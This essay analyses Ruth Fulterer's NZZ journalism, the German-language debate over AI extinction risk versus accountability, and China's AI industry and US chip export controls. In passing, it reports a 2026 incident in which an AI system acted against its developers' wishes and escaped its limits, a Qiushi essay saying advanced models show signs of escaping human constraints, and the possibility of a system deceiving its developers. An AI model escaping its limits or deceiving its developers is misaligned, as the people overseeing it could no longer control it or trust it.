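# Ruth Fulterer's journalism on AI safety and Chinese technology

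## Ruth Fulterer's work at the NZZ and how to read it for opinions

Ruth Fulterer became an editor for technology, science and mobility at the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a daily newspaper in Zurich, in January 2021. Fulterer writes in German, often about artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that build it. The articles cover the dispute over how dangerous AI is, OpenAI and its chatbot ChatGPT, attempts to regulate AI, and China's technology industry.

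It is hard to infer journalists' opinions from their newspaper articles. Reporters write much of the time about what other people think, editors often write the headlines, and interviewers may ask questions that express views they don't hold. Some of Fulterer's texts are therefore much better evidence of her views than others.

### Career and public appearances

The source for Fulterer's post and its starting date is HSLU, the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, which announced her as a keynote speaker for a conference on 20 April 2023. The organisers' biography mentions her "widely acclaimed articles" on the IT industry, most recently on AI and ChatGPT. Organisers tend to praise their speakers, so this is weak evidence that her articles were well received, but it shows what she was known for less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The biography doesn't describe the argument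 of her talk.

A month earlier the University of Zurich reported on a panel discussion about ChatGPT in teaching and research, which Fulterer moderated. The university's Institute of Computational Linguistics and its Digital Society Initiative organised it. According to *ChatGPT opened our eyes* (Hegelbach, 2023), the panellists agreed that universities should use the system in teaching. The linguist Noah Bubenhofer compared it to a calculator. Thomas Hidber, who heads teaching development at the university, wanted new forms of examination that would make cheating with AI impossible. The computational linguist Sarah Ebling described how chatbots could help people whose motor impairments make typing difficult. Fulterer appears only in the photograph and its caption. Since a moderator's job is to get others to talk, it would be a mistake to attribute the panel's rather cheerful view of ChatGPT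 to Fulterer.

Both events date from spring 2023. A library record from October 2023 also connects Fulterer with the NZZ, but it describes an interview from February. None of these documents shows whether Fulterer still held the post in 2026.

### The newspaper

The NZZ dates from 1780 and has readers in Germany as well as Switzerland. It is liberal-conservative, "liberal" in the European sense of favouring markets and a limited state. Swiss Review, a magazine for Swiss citizens abroad, described it as closely allied with the FDP, Switzerland's pro-business liberal party, and as the only Swiss newspaper to attract international attention.

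That description comes from an editorial about a fight over the paper's direction. In December 2014 the board pushed out the editor-in-chief, Markus Spillmann, and planned to replace him with Markus Somm, a journalist well to the right and the biographer of Christoph Blocher, the leading figure of the Swiss People's Party. The editorial staff of more than 200 journalists protested, and Eric Gujer got the job instead in 2015. Bueb (2026), in *Mark Dittli wird NZZ‑Chefredakteur* for the Berlin daily *taz*, reported that Mark Dittli, a finance and business journalist, is due to succeed Gujer on 1 February 2027. Bueb calls the choice a small revolution, because the paper had meant to fill the post from inside and Dittli comes from outside. Everything Fulterer wrote for the NZZ from 2021 to the end of 2026 appeared under Gujer, so the change does not affect how to read it.

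Fulterer's opinions can be judged only from texts she has signed, because a newspaper's owners and writers can disagree about its politics, as the protest of 2014 showed. Someone who knows only that she writes for the NZZ might guess that she dislikes AI regulation. The guess could be right, but her employer alone is not enough evidence for it.

### Terms that come up in the articles

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek both run on language models. At the Zurich panel, the computational linguist Rico Sennrich explained the idea with a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon invented in 1951, in which players guess the next letter or word of a hidden sentence. After "dogs", for example, "bark" is a better guess than "meow". A language model makes such guesses automatically, and neural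 networks, a kind of software loosely modelled on brain cells, let it base them on more and more of the preceding text. According to Hegelbach, Sennrich thought in March 2023 that little except the size of the models had changed since 2018, and he warned that ChatGPT could not tell fact from fiction.

AI safety means research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. German uses the same word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so an article about *KI-Sicherheit* may be about a system that misbehaves by itself or about protection against hackers. Readers can only tell which from the context.

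An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Reinhard Heil describes it similarly in the introduction to a German interview with the science-fiction author Karl von Wendt, writing that AI could get out of control and endanger the existence of all humanity, or at least severely and lastingly limit its potential for development. An existential catastrophe could therefore also be a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs.

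Two schools of thought have played a large part in the debate about such risks. One is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Part of the movement works on AI risk. In *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"), Müller traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's early writings. Müller writes that the movement took shape after economists began testing aid projects by experiment, which made it possible to rank charities by what they achieve for their cost.

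Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Critics often define it more strongly. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical guide from an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, defines it as the idea that far-future effects should "dominate" decisions, so that the probability of human extinction gets more weight than a present-day improvement such as building a hospital. Someone can think the far future very important and still choose to build the hospital, so an article that criticises the stronger view does not refute the milder one.

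The United States uses export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. According to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, Beijing has responded by making "independent and controllable" AI a key objective and by giving its heaviest state support to the semiconductor industry.

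### What each kind of text can show

An opinion piece, in German a *Kommentar*, is a signed article in which the journalist argues a view. It is the strongest evidence of what Fulterer thought on the day it was published. Because AI changes so fast, a comment from early 2023 should not be quoted as Fulterer's current position.

The NZZ labels its printed opinion pages, but only the signature on a text shows whose opinion it is. For example, page 18 of the NZZ (2025) for 15 October is headed "Meinung & Debatte" (opinion and debate) and includes a reader's letter about back pain and the city's mobile recycling yard.

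An analysis interprets events and may mix the author's judgement with reported facts, so a reader has to separate the two sentence by sentence. A news report is weaker evidence of the reporter's opinions. Someone has to choose whom to call and whose quotation to put last, but an editor may have made some of those choices, and a reporter may quote a critic at length because the critic had something new to say.

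Explainers, which set out how something works, look neutral but often contain judgements. After DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that could compete with the best American ones, Anna Weber explained to NZZ readers what open source means in AI in *Offene KI an der Weltspitze* (2025). Weber presents DeepSeek as a symbol of the rivalry between China and the United States, but adds that the conflict between open and closed AI is deeper. Plenty of people in Washington would dispute that judgement. Fulterer writes for the same newspaper on the same subjects, so someone searching for the NZZ's view of DeepSeek could easily attribute Weber's judgement to her.

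Texts without a visible byline pose the same risk. A question-and-answer piece on DeepSeek, reposted by a user in the forum of the German site ComputerBase, appears to come from the NZZ. It calls the chatbot almost free and warns that the chatbot is subject to Chinese law, and therefore to censorship and state propaganda. At one point it refers to a test by the NZZ, so it is written in the newspaper's voice. The piece is not evidence of Fulterer's views because it doesn't name its author.

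Interviews mostly show what the interviewee thinks, but the introduction is often in the journalist's own voice, and the questions show what the journalist thought worth asking. Talks and podcasts can be nearly as useful as opinion pieces, because people tend to say things in conversation that they would cut from an article. Using them requires a recording or transcript, and neither is available for the two 2023 events. Moderating a panel reveals the least about a journalist's opinions.

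### A worked example: the Hassabis interview

On 6 February 2023 the NZZ published an interview with Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, Google's AI company. A research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosts a partial Google machine translation of it, titled *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (2023). ChatGPT was then just over two months old, and Google had no public rival to it.

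Two sentences from the introduction show the difference between Fulterer's own opinions and claims she reports. "These are particularly difficult times for his company" is not attributed to anyone, so the judgement is hers. The other sentence begins "Hassabis says today that his early chess career prepared him" and goes on to mention the pressure of the present. Fulterer vouches only that Hassabis said this, not that childhood chess really prepared him to run an AI company.

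Fulterer's own voice is slightly more evident in that introduction, which counts Hassabis among the polymaths of the day, describes OpenAI as having set off a "hype" with ChatGPT, and portrays Google as worried about its position of power. These are judgements about people and companies, not about whether AI is dangerous. German speakers use "hype" for any surge of excitement, so that one word is too little evidence to call her a sceptic.

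Fulterer's interview questions need more careful reading. In one, she tells Hassabis that Google and DeepMind had held back their language AI over "security concerns", that OpenAI had dared to go ahead, and that people were suddenly talking of Google search as obsolete. She then asks whether he is under pressure. She is most likely stating the uncomfortable version of events to get an answer, as interviewers do, though a reader looking for opinions could see admiration for OpenAI's nerve or disapproval of its haste. She also uses the phrase "there's talk of", which attributes the claim about Google search to nobody in particular.

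Hassabis's answer is the part that matters most for AI safety. He says ChatGPT sometimes gives false answers, which is harmless in a chatbot for entertainment but much less so in one that gives medical advice. He adds that nobody can test a learning system completely, so an error rate of zero will be very hard to reach. It would be wrong for an article about Fulterer to quote this as her own worry, even if she shares it.

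The headline also quotes Hassabis, whose "research soul" was disappointed that the solution to language AI was so inelegant, just more computing power and more data. In the interview itself he was only "a bit disappointed". Headlines commonly sharpen things like this, and editors often write them, so they are poor evidence of a writer's opinions even when the article is an opinion piece.

Translation also makes her articles harder to interpret. The English text uses "speech AI", "voice AI" and "language AI", almost certainly for one German word, *Sprach-KI*. The "security concerns" were probably *Sicherheitsbedenken*, which in this context would mean concerns about safety. German also has a verb form that marks reported speech, so a writer can pass on someone's claims for several sentences without repeating "he said". English has no equivalent, and a machine translation can turn such sentences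 into direct statements by the author. Halfway through the interview, Fulterer summarises what Hassabis had hinted about Google's coming chatbot. In English, the summary includes the remark that Google's database of sorted knowledge "could complete the language AI". Without the German, a reader can't tell whether that is Fulterer's idea or Hassabis's hint.

A second English version is even less useful for this purpose. Martin Walker's translation, *Interview with Demis Hassabis, CEO and Co-Founder of DeepMind* (2023), appeared in *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It leaves out most of the interviewer's comments and the details of the questions, which is a sensible way to present Hassabis but removes almost everything that came from Fulterer. Her name is in the title, but the library catalogue lists Walker as the author.

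### How much is open to readers

Much of the NZZ's archive is behind a paywall, and the free copies on other websites are often incomplete. MIT's copy of one interview ends after six questions, four about chatbots and two about DeepMind's scientific work, and refers readers to the NZZ for the rest. None of the six concerns existential risk, but Fulterer may have raised it later in the interview.

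The freely available copies are not a fair sample either. Universities and research centres tend to repost articles that feature their own people or field, and these are mainly interviews and features. Press offices have less reason to repost an opinion piece in which a journalist takes a side on AI regulation. The free copies therefore probably over-represent articles in which Fulterer presents other people's views, and an opinion of hers that is missing from them may well have been published behind the paywall.

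## Articles on AI risk, OpenAI and AI regulation

The search found no signed text by Fulterer outside the NZZ's own website on whether AI could destroy or disempower humanity; on effective altruism and longtermism; on the OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of the company's head, Sam Altman, in November 2023; or on AI regulation. This is a gap in access and does not mean that she wrote nothing on these subjects. The search on regulation, meaning Swiss plans and the EU AI Act (the European Union's law that sets duties according to how risky a use or model is), was also limited. The AI articles that HSLU praised may address some of these subjects.

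The Hassabis interview comes closest, but it appeared nine months before the board dismissed Altman, and Fulterer asks about OpenAI only as a competitor of Google. A single interview also can't show whether her position changed between 2021 and 2026.

NZZ's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) is a supplement about schools and universities. It may turn up in a search of the newspaper for the week of Altman's dismissal because it is dated 22 November, the day OpenAI announced his return. Robin Schwarzenbach, who was responsible for the supplement, wrote the editorial and an article about a teacher who chats with Gretchen from Goethe's *Faust*. Reto U. Schneider wrote the long piece on universities, and Stephanie Caminada looked at an app that coaches children for an entrance exam. Schwarzenbach tells teachers not to be afraid of AI and adds that people are far better than ChatGPT at being creative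 or critical. That judgement, which is Schwarzenbach's and not Fulterer's, has aged badly.

### The charge that talk of extinction shifts responsibility

A comment by Fulterer on existential risk would enter a dispute that was still going on in the German-language press in 2026. Some people think AI could end humanity or take power from it, while others think such talk distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing. Bergt's *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (2026), an interview in the *taz*, opens by bluntly stating the second view, that tech bosses who fantasise about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility. The headline quotes Züger, an AI researcher, as calling irresponsibility the main problem.

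If the head of a company warns that a future machine may kill everyone, the warning could draw attention away from what the company sold last year and whom it hurt. It could also make the machine look like something that simply arrives. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, made this point in a blog post about a 2026 *Der Spiegel* cover titled "Deadly Intelligence", writing that AI systems are "not a force of nature" because people develop them, deploy them and answer for them.

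All of that can be true and extinction can still be a real danger, since a company may have selfish reasons for giving a correct warning. Such warnings also don't obviously excuse anyone from responsibility, because a chief executive who has said publicly that the product might kill everyone will find it hard to plead ignorance later.

HIIG also describes the fear of AI, like weavers' fear of mechanical looms and the fear of the atomic bomb, as an example of an old human reflex to fear powerful tools. The bomb is an odd example, because people built it, governments were responsible for it, and it really could have destroyed civilisation. Those who feared the worst often also demanded that governments answer for their arsenals. So the fact that humans make AI is no reason to worry less about extinction, though it is a good reason to ask who is in charge.

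Events in September 2026 made it harder to keep the two worries apart. On 12 September, a week before the *taz* interview, ntv's *Anthropic-Chef fordert langsameres Tempo bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower AI development after a recent incident, and that Elon Musk and Altman agreed. If an AI system does things that its developers did not want and failed to stop, someone has to answer for the damage, and the event is also evidence about loss of control. The strength of that evidence depends on the case, and a system that escapes its limits once is still far from one that could resist all efforts to shut it down. But dismissing worries about control as science fiction is less convincing than it was in 2023, and readers of Fulterer's early articles on the subject should allow for that.

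A sceptic could still fairly complain that the companies called for a slower pace while they went on building, but that complaint is about their conduct and doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

### AlgorithmWatch's case for accountability first

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the most careful case for the other side in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that AlgorithmWatch published that September. They don't dismiss long-term risks, but they reject a debate centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, and on superintelligence, which would exceed humans in most domains. Models have become much more capable since then, so "hypothetical" now fits AGI less well.

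Loi and colleagues begin with what they call technological determinism. Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had argued that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year, and that this growth would have to nearly stop for business to go on as usual. According to Loi and colleagues, people start by assuming that AGI has some probability and end by treating it as a given. Every other policy then has to fit around its arrival, and nobody asks whether a society might choose to promote or avoid it.

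The objection works well against optimists who see little reason to worry about AI's electricity use in the meantime because they expect AI to deliver fusion power soon. Hassabis made a similar argument in 2025, telling the *Guardian* that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the energy it needs. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if fusion comes too late. They add that plentiful energy would not necessarily help a place where data centres use up the water.

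The objection about determinism is much weaker against people who fear extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, is cited as an example of determinism, but his 2023 essay in *Time* demanded that the world "shut it all down". Someone who thought progress in AI was inevitable would not demand that. The September 2026 call for a slower pace also treats the speed of development as something people can decide.

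Loi and colleagues next criticize how some longtermists rank actions by expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value. Suppose a trillion people might live in the future. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million then counts as saving a million lives, and ranks above a hospital that saves ten thousand. If the assumed future population is large enough, the measure ranks higher however small its effect. They object that any concern about people alive today, including their human rights, can then be dismissed as unimportant by comparison.

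That is a serious problem for the calculation, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on it. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance that AI will kill them all means 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. Many people who work on AI risk reason this way and have no particular view about the far future. A journalist could reject longtermism entirely and still take extinction seriously, so an article by Fulterer against longtermism would not show what she thinks about the danger from AI.

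This shorter argument depends entirely on the 1%, and Loi and colleagues object to that figure too. They write that expected utility theory ideally uses objective probabilities, such as the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses, whereas the probabilities attached to AGI come from expert opinion about something that has never happened. This is only half right as a point about the theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed a version for personal degrees of belief, because most decisions can't be based on observed frequencies. Governments had no frequencies for nuclear war either, and they were right to plan for it.

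The practical part of the objection is stronger. Experts disagree widely about AI, and their estimates can shift within a year. A figure such as 80 million looks like a measurement but is as uncertain as the estimates behind it. The sensible response is to treat it as a rough reason for concern and to distrust any policy that makes sense at 1% but not at 0.1%.

Loi and colleagues then argue that human rights violations could also contribute to existential risk. Such violations may erode democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to coordinate with others, and countries that can't coordinate may be unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones), and suspect that longtermists neglect it because shorter chains of cause and effect are easier to model. They admit that nobody has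 done the research needed to show such a bias.

The usual reply, that long chains are improbable, doesn't favour either side. If each of the three steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of one in eight. But the story about AI also has several steps: someone has to build a very capable system, it has to have the wrong goals, and people have to fail to stop it. More interestingly, a longtermist could accept this argument for accountability completely, while still caring as much about extinction, and start paying for the defence of courts and elections.

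Their objection about neutrality is more fundamental. Because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, a policy of preventing it looks politically neutral. Dignity and justice are harder to quantify and drop out of the comparison, and Loi and colleagues see this as a way of adopting utilitarian ethics without a debate. They prefer a view on which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights.

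Such a view also gives strong reasons to prevent extinction, since killing everyone alive would violate every right they have. The two sides disagree about what a government may do for a small reduction in risk. For example, a law might let officials watch everyone's computer use to catch somebody building a dangerous system. A calculation that includes trillions of future people could justify this law even if it hardly helped. Someone who puts rights first would want to know much more, and most voters probably would too.

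### Money, influence and what accountability would involve

Part of Loi and colleagues' argument is that existential risk is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Companies can then look responsible by funding safety research while they avoid being held accountable for the harm they do now.

The argument leaves out the cases in between, where an AI system can do serious damage that people survive and the company may then face lawsuits and new laws. ntv's report suggests that one incident was enough to make the heads of large AI companies talk about slowing down, which would cost them money. But a slower pace for everybody would also protect whoever is ahead. The companies' statements could reflect a response to the incident or an attempt to protect a lead, and only what they do later can show which.

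Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also mention OpenAI grants since 2023 for work on the safety of "superhuman" systems, and the Alignment Project, a British programme supported by governments, companies and charities. These efforts are large, but the three claim they are "outsized" without saying how much funding goes to work on discrimination, labour conditions or misinformation, which is needed for the comparison.

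Their best example of political influence is from Washington. An Open Philanthropy fellowship programme placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that the foundation had access, but not that the access changed any rule, and organisations that work on present harms also try to place their people in such offices. Still, a reporter who covers AI policy ought to tell readers who paid for an adviser.

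Loi and colleagues' most important claim for the dispute is that the two sides cannot really work together. They accept that research on long-term safety and work on present accountability could inform each other in theory. But they think this fails in practice, because a method that gives overwhelming weight to extinction will override everything else.

It would if people followed it strictly, but few laws are written that way. A duty to report serious incidents helps people harmed by a faulty system, and it also helps governments see whether developers are losing control of their models. The same goes for outside testing and rules on who pays for damage. But a foundation with one budget or a parliament with one free week does have to choose what comes first. AlgorithmWatch says present harms should, because there is evidence for them and the people affected can say what they need.

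The organisation's own work gives some idea of what that would mean. It develops tools for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and it investigates data centres, the conditions of workers who help train AI, and discrimination by algorithms. It also studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. An American company could easily overlook such a fault, and someone worried only about extinction would have no reason to look for it.

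None of these projects would catch a system that was deceiving its developers. A rights assessment examines whom a known use might hurt, while the fear about loss of control is that a system will do something outside any use its makers had in mind. Loi and colleagues call for "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but none of the work they list is designed for that case. They argue more convincingly that a state that has learned to inspect AI companies and hold them accountable for ordinary harm will be better prepared if something worse happens. That seems right, provided the inspectors also learn to test for the more serious dangers.

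### Swiss regulation

Angela Müller, one of the three writers of the AlgorithmWatch paper, has applied the same thinking to Switzerland. In *KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature"), Heimann interviewed her for the news site Watson about why the country is slow to regulate AI. The title is a quote from Müller, and another version of the headline attributes the delay to intensive lobbying.

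Companies do lobby against rules that would cost them money, but a delay that follows lobbying may have other causes. A small country next to the EU has an obvious reason to wait and see how the EU AI Act works, since many of its companies will have to comply with that law anyway to sell to their neighbours. A government may also believe that its existing laws on data protection and liability cover most cases. To test the charge of lobbying, a reporter would have to find out who met whom and what changed in the drafts afterwards.

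## Articles on China's AI industry and its rivalry with the United States

A search outside the NZZ's own website found no articles by Fulterer about China, whether on Chinese technology companies and their language models, American export controls on chips or Beijing's AI rules. Her claims on these subjects are therefore unknown, as is whether she has ever reported from China.

HSLU's biography of her doesn't mention China either, but it dates from April 2023. The Chinese state approved its first language models for public release four months later, and DeepSeek's R1, which caused American technology shares to fall sharply, came out in January 2025. Fulterer may well have written about Chinese AI since then, though the NZZ had other people who could cover it.

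### What the NZZ wrote about DeepSeek

Four of them, Gioia da Silva, Philipp Wolf, Leonid Leiva Ariosa and Katrin Büchenbacher, wrote the NZZ's explainer of 27 January 2025, the unsigned piece from the ComputerBase forum. They rate R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1 in performance and speed, and list uses from maths problems to wedding planning. They also give practical advice, noting for example that DeepSeek said people could try the chatbot online without signing up, but that this didn't work when the NZZ tried it.

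The four also tested the chatbot for censorship, and it wrote out answers that were then deleted. Since the model could write the answers, something else must have removed them, most likely a filter that checks the text as it appears. Such a filter would be part of DeepSeek's website or app, so people who download the model and run it themselves, an option the explainer mentions, would avoid it. However, the full version of R1 is far too big for an ordinary laptop.

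Downloading a model does not remove censorship introduced during training. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, tested DeepSeek's V3 model together with Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. In RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Arnaud Froger, head of its investigation desk, describes the models as "fed by propaganda". If that is right, many users will get the official version of events, with no disappearing answer to make them suspicious.

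Froger also writes that Chinese models offer "no prospect of access to reliable information at this stage". That is too sweeping, because a model can be useless on Chinese politics and still be reliable at maths or programming. But it is a fair warning about news, and it concerns many people, since DeepSeek claims more than 600 million users and Baidu also runs China's largest search engine.

The explainer lists the release of DeepSeek's source code among the main differences from ChatGPT. The important release was the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Writing in the NZZ twelve days later, Weber explains more precisely that this allows anyone to download the model, change it and pass it on. But outsiders can't tell from the weights which texts DeepSeek used for training, so they can check Froger's charge only by asking the model questions and judging the answers.

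### Whether export controls work

R1 also raised the question of whether American export controls had failed, and da Silva and colleagues give arguments on both sides.

The controls limit how powerful chips exported to China can be. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, responded by making weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. The Trump administration blocked even the H20 for a while, then announced in July 2025 that it would allow sales again. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, complained at a conference that month that the White House showed "no real leadership on this issue", according to Fortune (2025).

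The chip controls could have slowed DeepSeek down without stopping it. The Chinese start-up had limited access to the best chips and still built a model that could compete with an American one. That doesn't prove the controls failed, because it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. A company that is short of chips also has a strong reason to use them efficiently.

Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* quotes an expert, Dawani, who says that Chinese researchers are learning to get more out of less and that such techniques spread quickly once they mature. That would make a lead in computing power matter less over time. But Dawani also thinks that China's AI industry is still "deeply dependent" on American chips, and estimates that about 75% of the chips used to train models in Chinese data centres run on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.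 Dawani also estimates that Nvidia has shipped more than a million H20s to China since late 2024, five times the projected shipments of Huawei's new Ascend chip.

These figures are evidence of dependence, but they don't show that the controls work. The million H20s were exported legally. A country that wanted to deprive its rival of computing power would be unlikely to have allowed the sales unless it thought that keeping Chinese companies on Nvidia's software justified them.

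A serious argument for letting Nvidia sell its weaker chips in China is that a ban would lead Chinese buyers to turn to Huawei and pay for its next generation of chips. *Fortune* reported in August 2025 that Huawei's chips, made with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, lagged behind Nvidia's best but compared well with the ones Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. However, allowing the sales would give Chinese developers more computing power now. The choice depends largely on how fast Huawei can increase production, and people who disagree about export controls often disagree about that.

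Huawei was still far behind its American rivals in late 2026. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI examined Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch estimated that the site had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. One site is only a rough guide to the country's total capacity, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites. Still, sixteen months after the MERICS report of July 2025, Beijing's support for semiconductors had clearly not closed the gap with the United States.

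Chinese companies have nevertheless kept producing models that worry their American competitors. Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Chinas neuer KI-Riese Moonshot AI fordert US-Dominanz heraus* (2026) reported in July that a new language model from the start-up Moonshot AI was putting the United States under pressure. One would expect good models built with far less computing power if the controls were slowing China down without stopping it, but also if Chinese chipmaking were behind for reasons of its own. Any journalist who says the controls have simply "worked" or "failed" therefore claims more than the evidence shows.

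### Chinese rules and Beijing's view of AI safety

Chinese companies need state approval to offer a language model to the public. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes China's late start to these requirements. The first eight approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, reached the public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. The number of approved models then grew to 117. Alibaba alone invested billions in at least five of the leading start-ups while developing its own model, Qwen.

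So the rules delayed the industry but didn't stop it from developing. A similar delay could do more harm in Europe. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu didn't have to catch up with a rival that had already won its customers.

This kind of approval mostly concerns what a chatbot may say. An approved model could still pose the dangers that worry people who work on AI safety, such as helping someone build a weapon or evading its developers' control. German-language reports from 2026 seem to contradict each other about how Beijing views those dangers.

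*Chinas Staatschef Xi fordert Kontrolle und Offenheit bei KI-Wettstreit mit den USA* (Lercher, 2026) reports that in July Xi Jinping called for more control over how people use AI and more open access to it. Both demands suit his government, because control at home helps keep the Communist Party in charge and openness abroad would help an industry that the United States has cut off from the best chips.

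In *Auch Chinas KP-Führung fürchtet Kontrollverlust durch KI*, Kretschmer (2026) reported in September that China's Communist Party leadership also fears losing control through AI, but that officials worry mainly about their own hold on power. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), published on the Austrian news site Jetzt less than two weeks later, Lin (2026) described Chinese developers who dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy. The article's introduction describes China as shrugging off loss of control as a purely American problem.

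The two accounts can be reconciled, because Kretschmer writes about officials and Lin mostly about companies. An engineer trying to overtake OpenAI can find the warnings self-serving while a Party official finds them alarming. Kretschmer contrasts fear for humanity with fear for the Party's power, but these partly overlap. A system that nobody could control would end the Party's power along with everyone else's, so a selfish official also has a reason to worry about it.

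By November it was hard to argue that the Chinese Communist Party, at least, saw loss of control over AI as an American problem. An essay in its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. The same month ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported that the country's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

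Essays and promises are not legally binding, and Beijing may still write rules that mostly protect the Party. A government can also fear AI while racing to build it.

### The complaint about Western coverage

Some critics think Western journalists see Chinese technology too much as a move in a contest between states. When DeepSeek released R1, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that made Americans fear they had fallen behind. Malik (2025) replied in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the comparison revealed less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses". Angela Huyue Zhang also begins an opinion piece on DeepSeek with Sputnik, and argues that the company's success is a matter of market competition rather than great-power rivalry.

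Zhang has a point, since DeepSeek offered for almost nothing what OpenAI charged for, and a cheap rival from Texas would have frightened investors too. But a Texan company could have bought any chip it could afford, and would not have had to censor its answers for Beijing. Governments shaped both the product and the conditions under which DeepSeek built it, so a reporter who left them out would miss a large part of the story.

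Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the podcast Sinica, raises a different problem in *How We Talk About China, with Kaiser Kuo*, an Audible episode recorded in Zurich. He discusses why the West is so often "stunned" by Chinese breakthroughs, first in electric cars and green technology and then in AI. This complaint is more damaging, because repeated surprise suggests that reporters were not paying attention between breakthroughs. MERICS had counted 117 approved language models well before R1, so its readers had less reason to be surprised when one company in that crowded market built a good one.

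Journalists who look only at the race may also miss what people in China do with AI. NüVoices' *Grace Shao, China’s AI boom and the myth of US-China race* (2025), a podcast with a technology analyst, discusses how the two countries use AI differently. Schwartz reports in *Was wirklich hinter Chinas Tech-Optimismus steckt* that in March 2026 about 1,000 people, including schoolchildren and pensioners, went to the technology company Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed. Its logo is a lobster, and users began to speak fondly of "raising lobsters". The agent answers emails, fills in forms and checks people in for flights. According to Schwartz, Europeans mostly worry that such a program might delete all their emails.

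Schwartz attributes the optimism to more than consumers' enthusiasm. The Chinese state offered millions in subsidies to companies that used OpenClaw, and she names fear as the second reason for the optimism. Her article also covers how politics affects people's lives in Shenzhen.

The German-language coverage partly supports the critics. The headlines on the articles by Lercher, Lin and Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen all describe Chinese AI in relation to the United States. The NZZ's coverage of DeepSeek is more mixed. Weber gives more weight to open and closed AI than to the rivalry, and da Silva and colleagues spend part of their explainer on how to use the chatbot. The sample is small, and searching for articles about the rivalry favors those that frame Chinese AI this way. The Chinese companies in Lin's article also want to overtake the Americans, so Western reporters did not invent the race.
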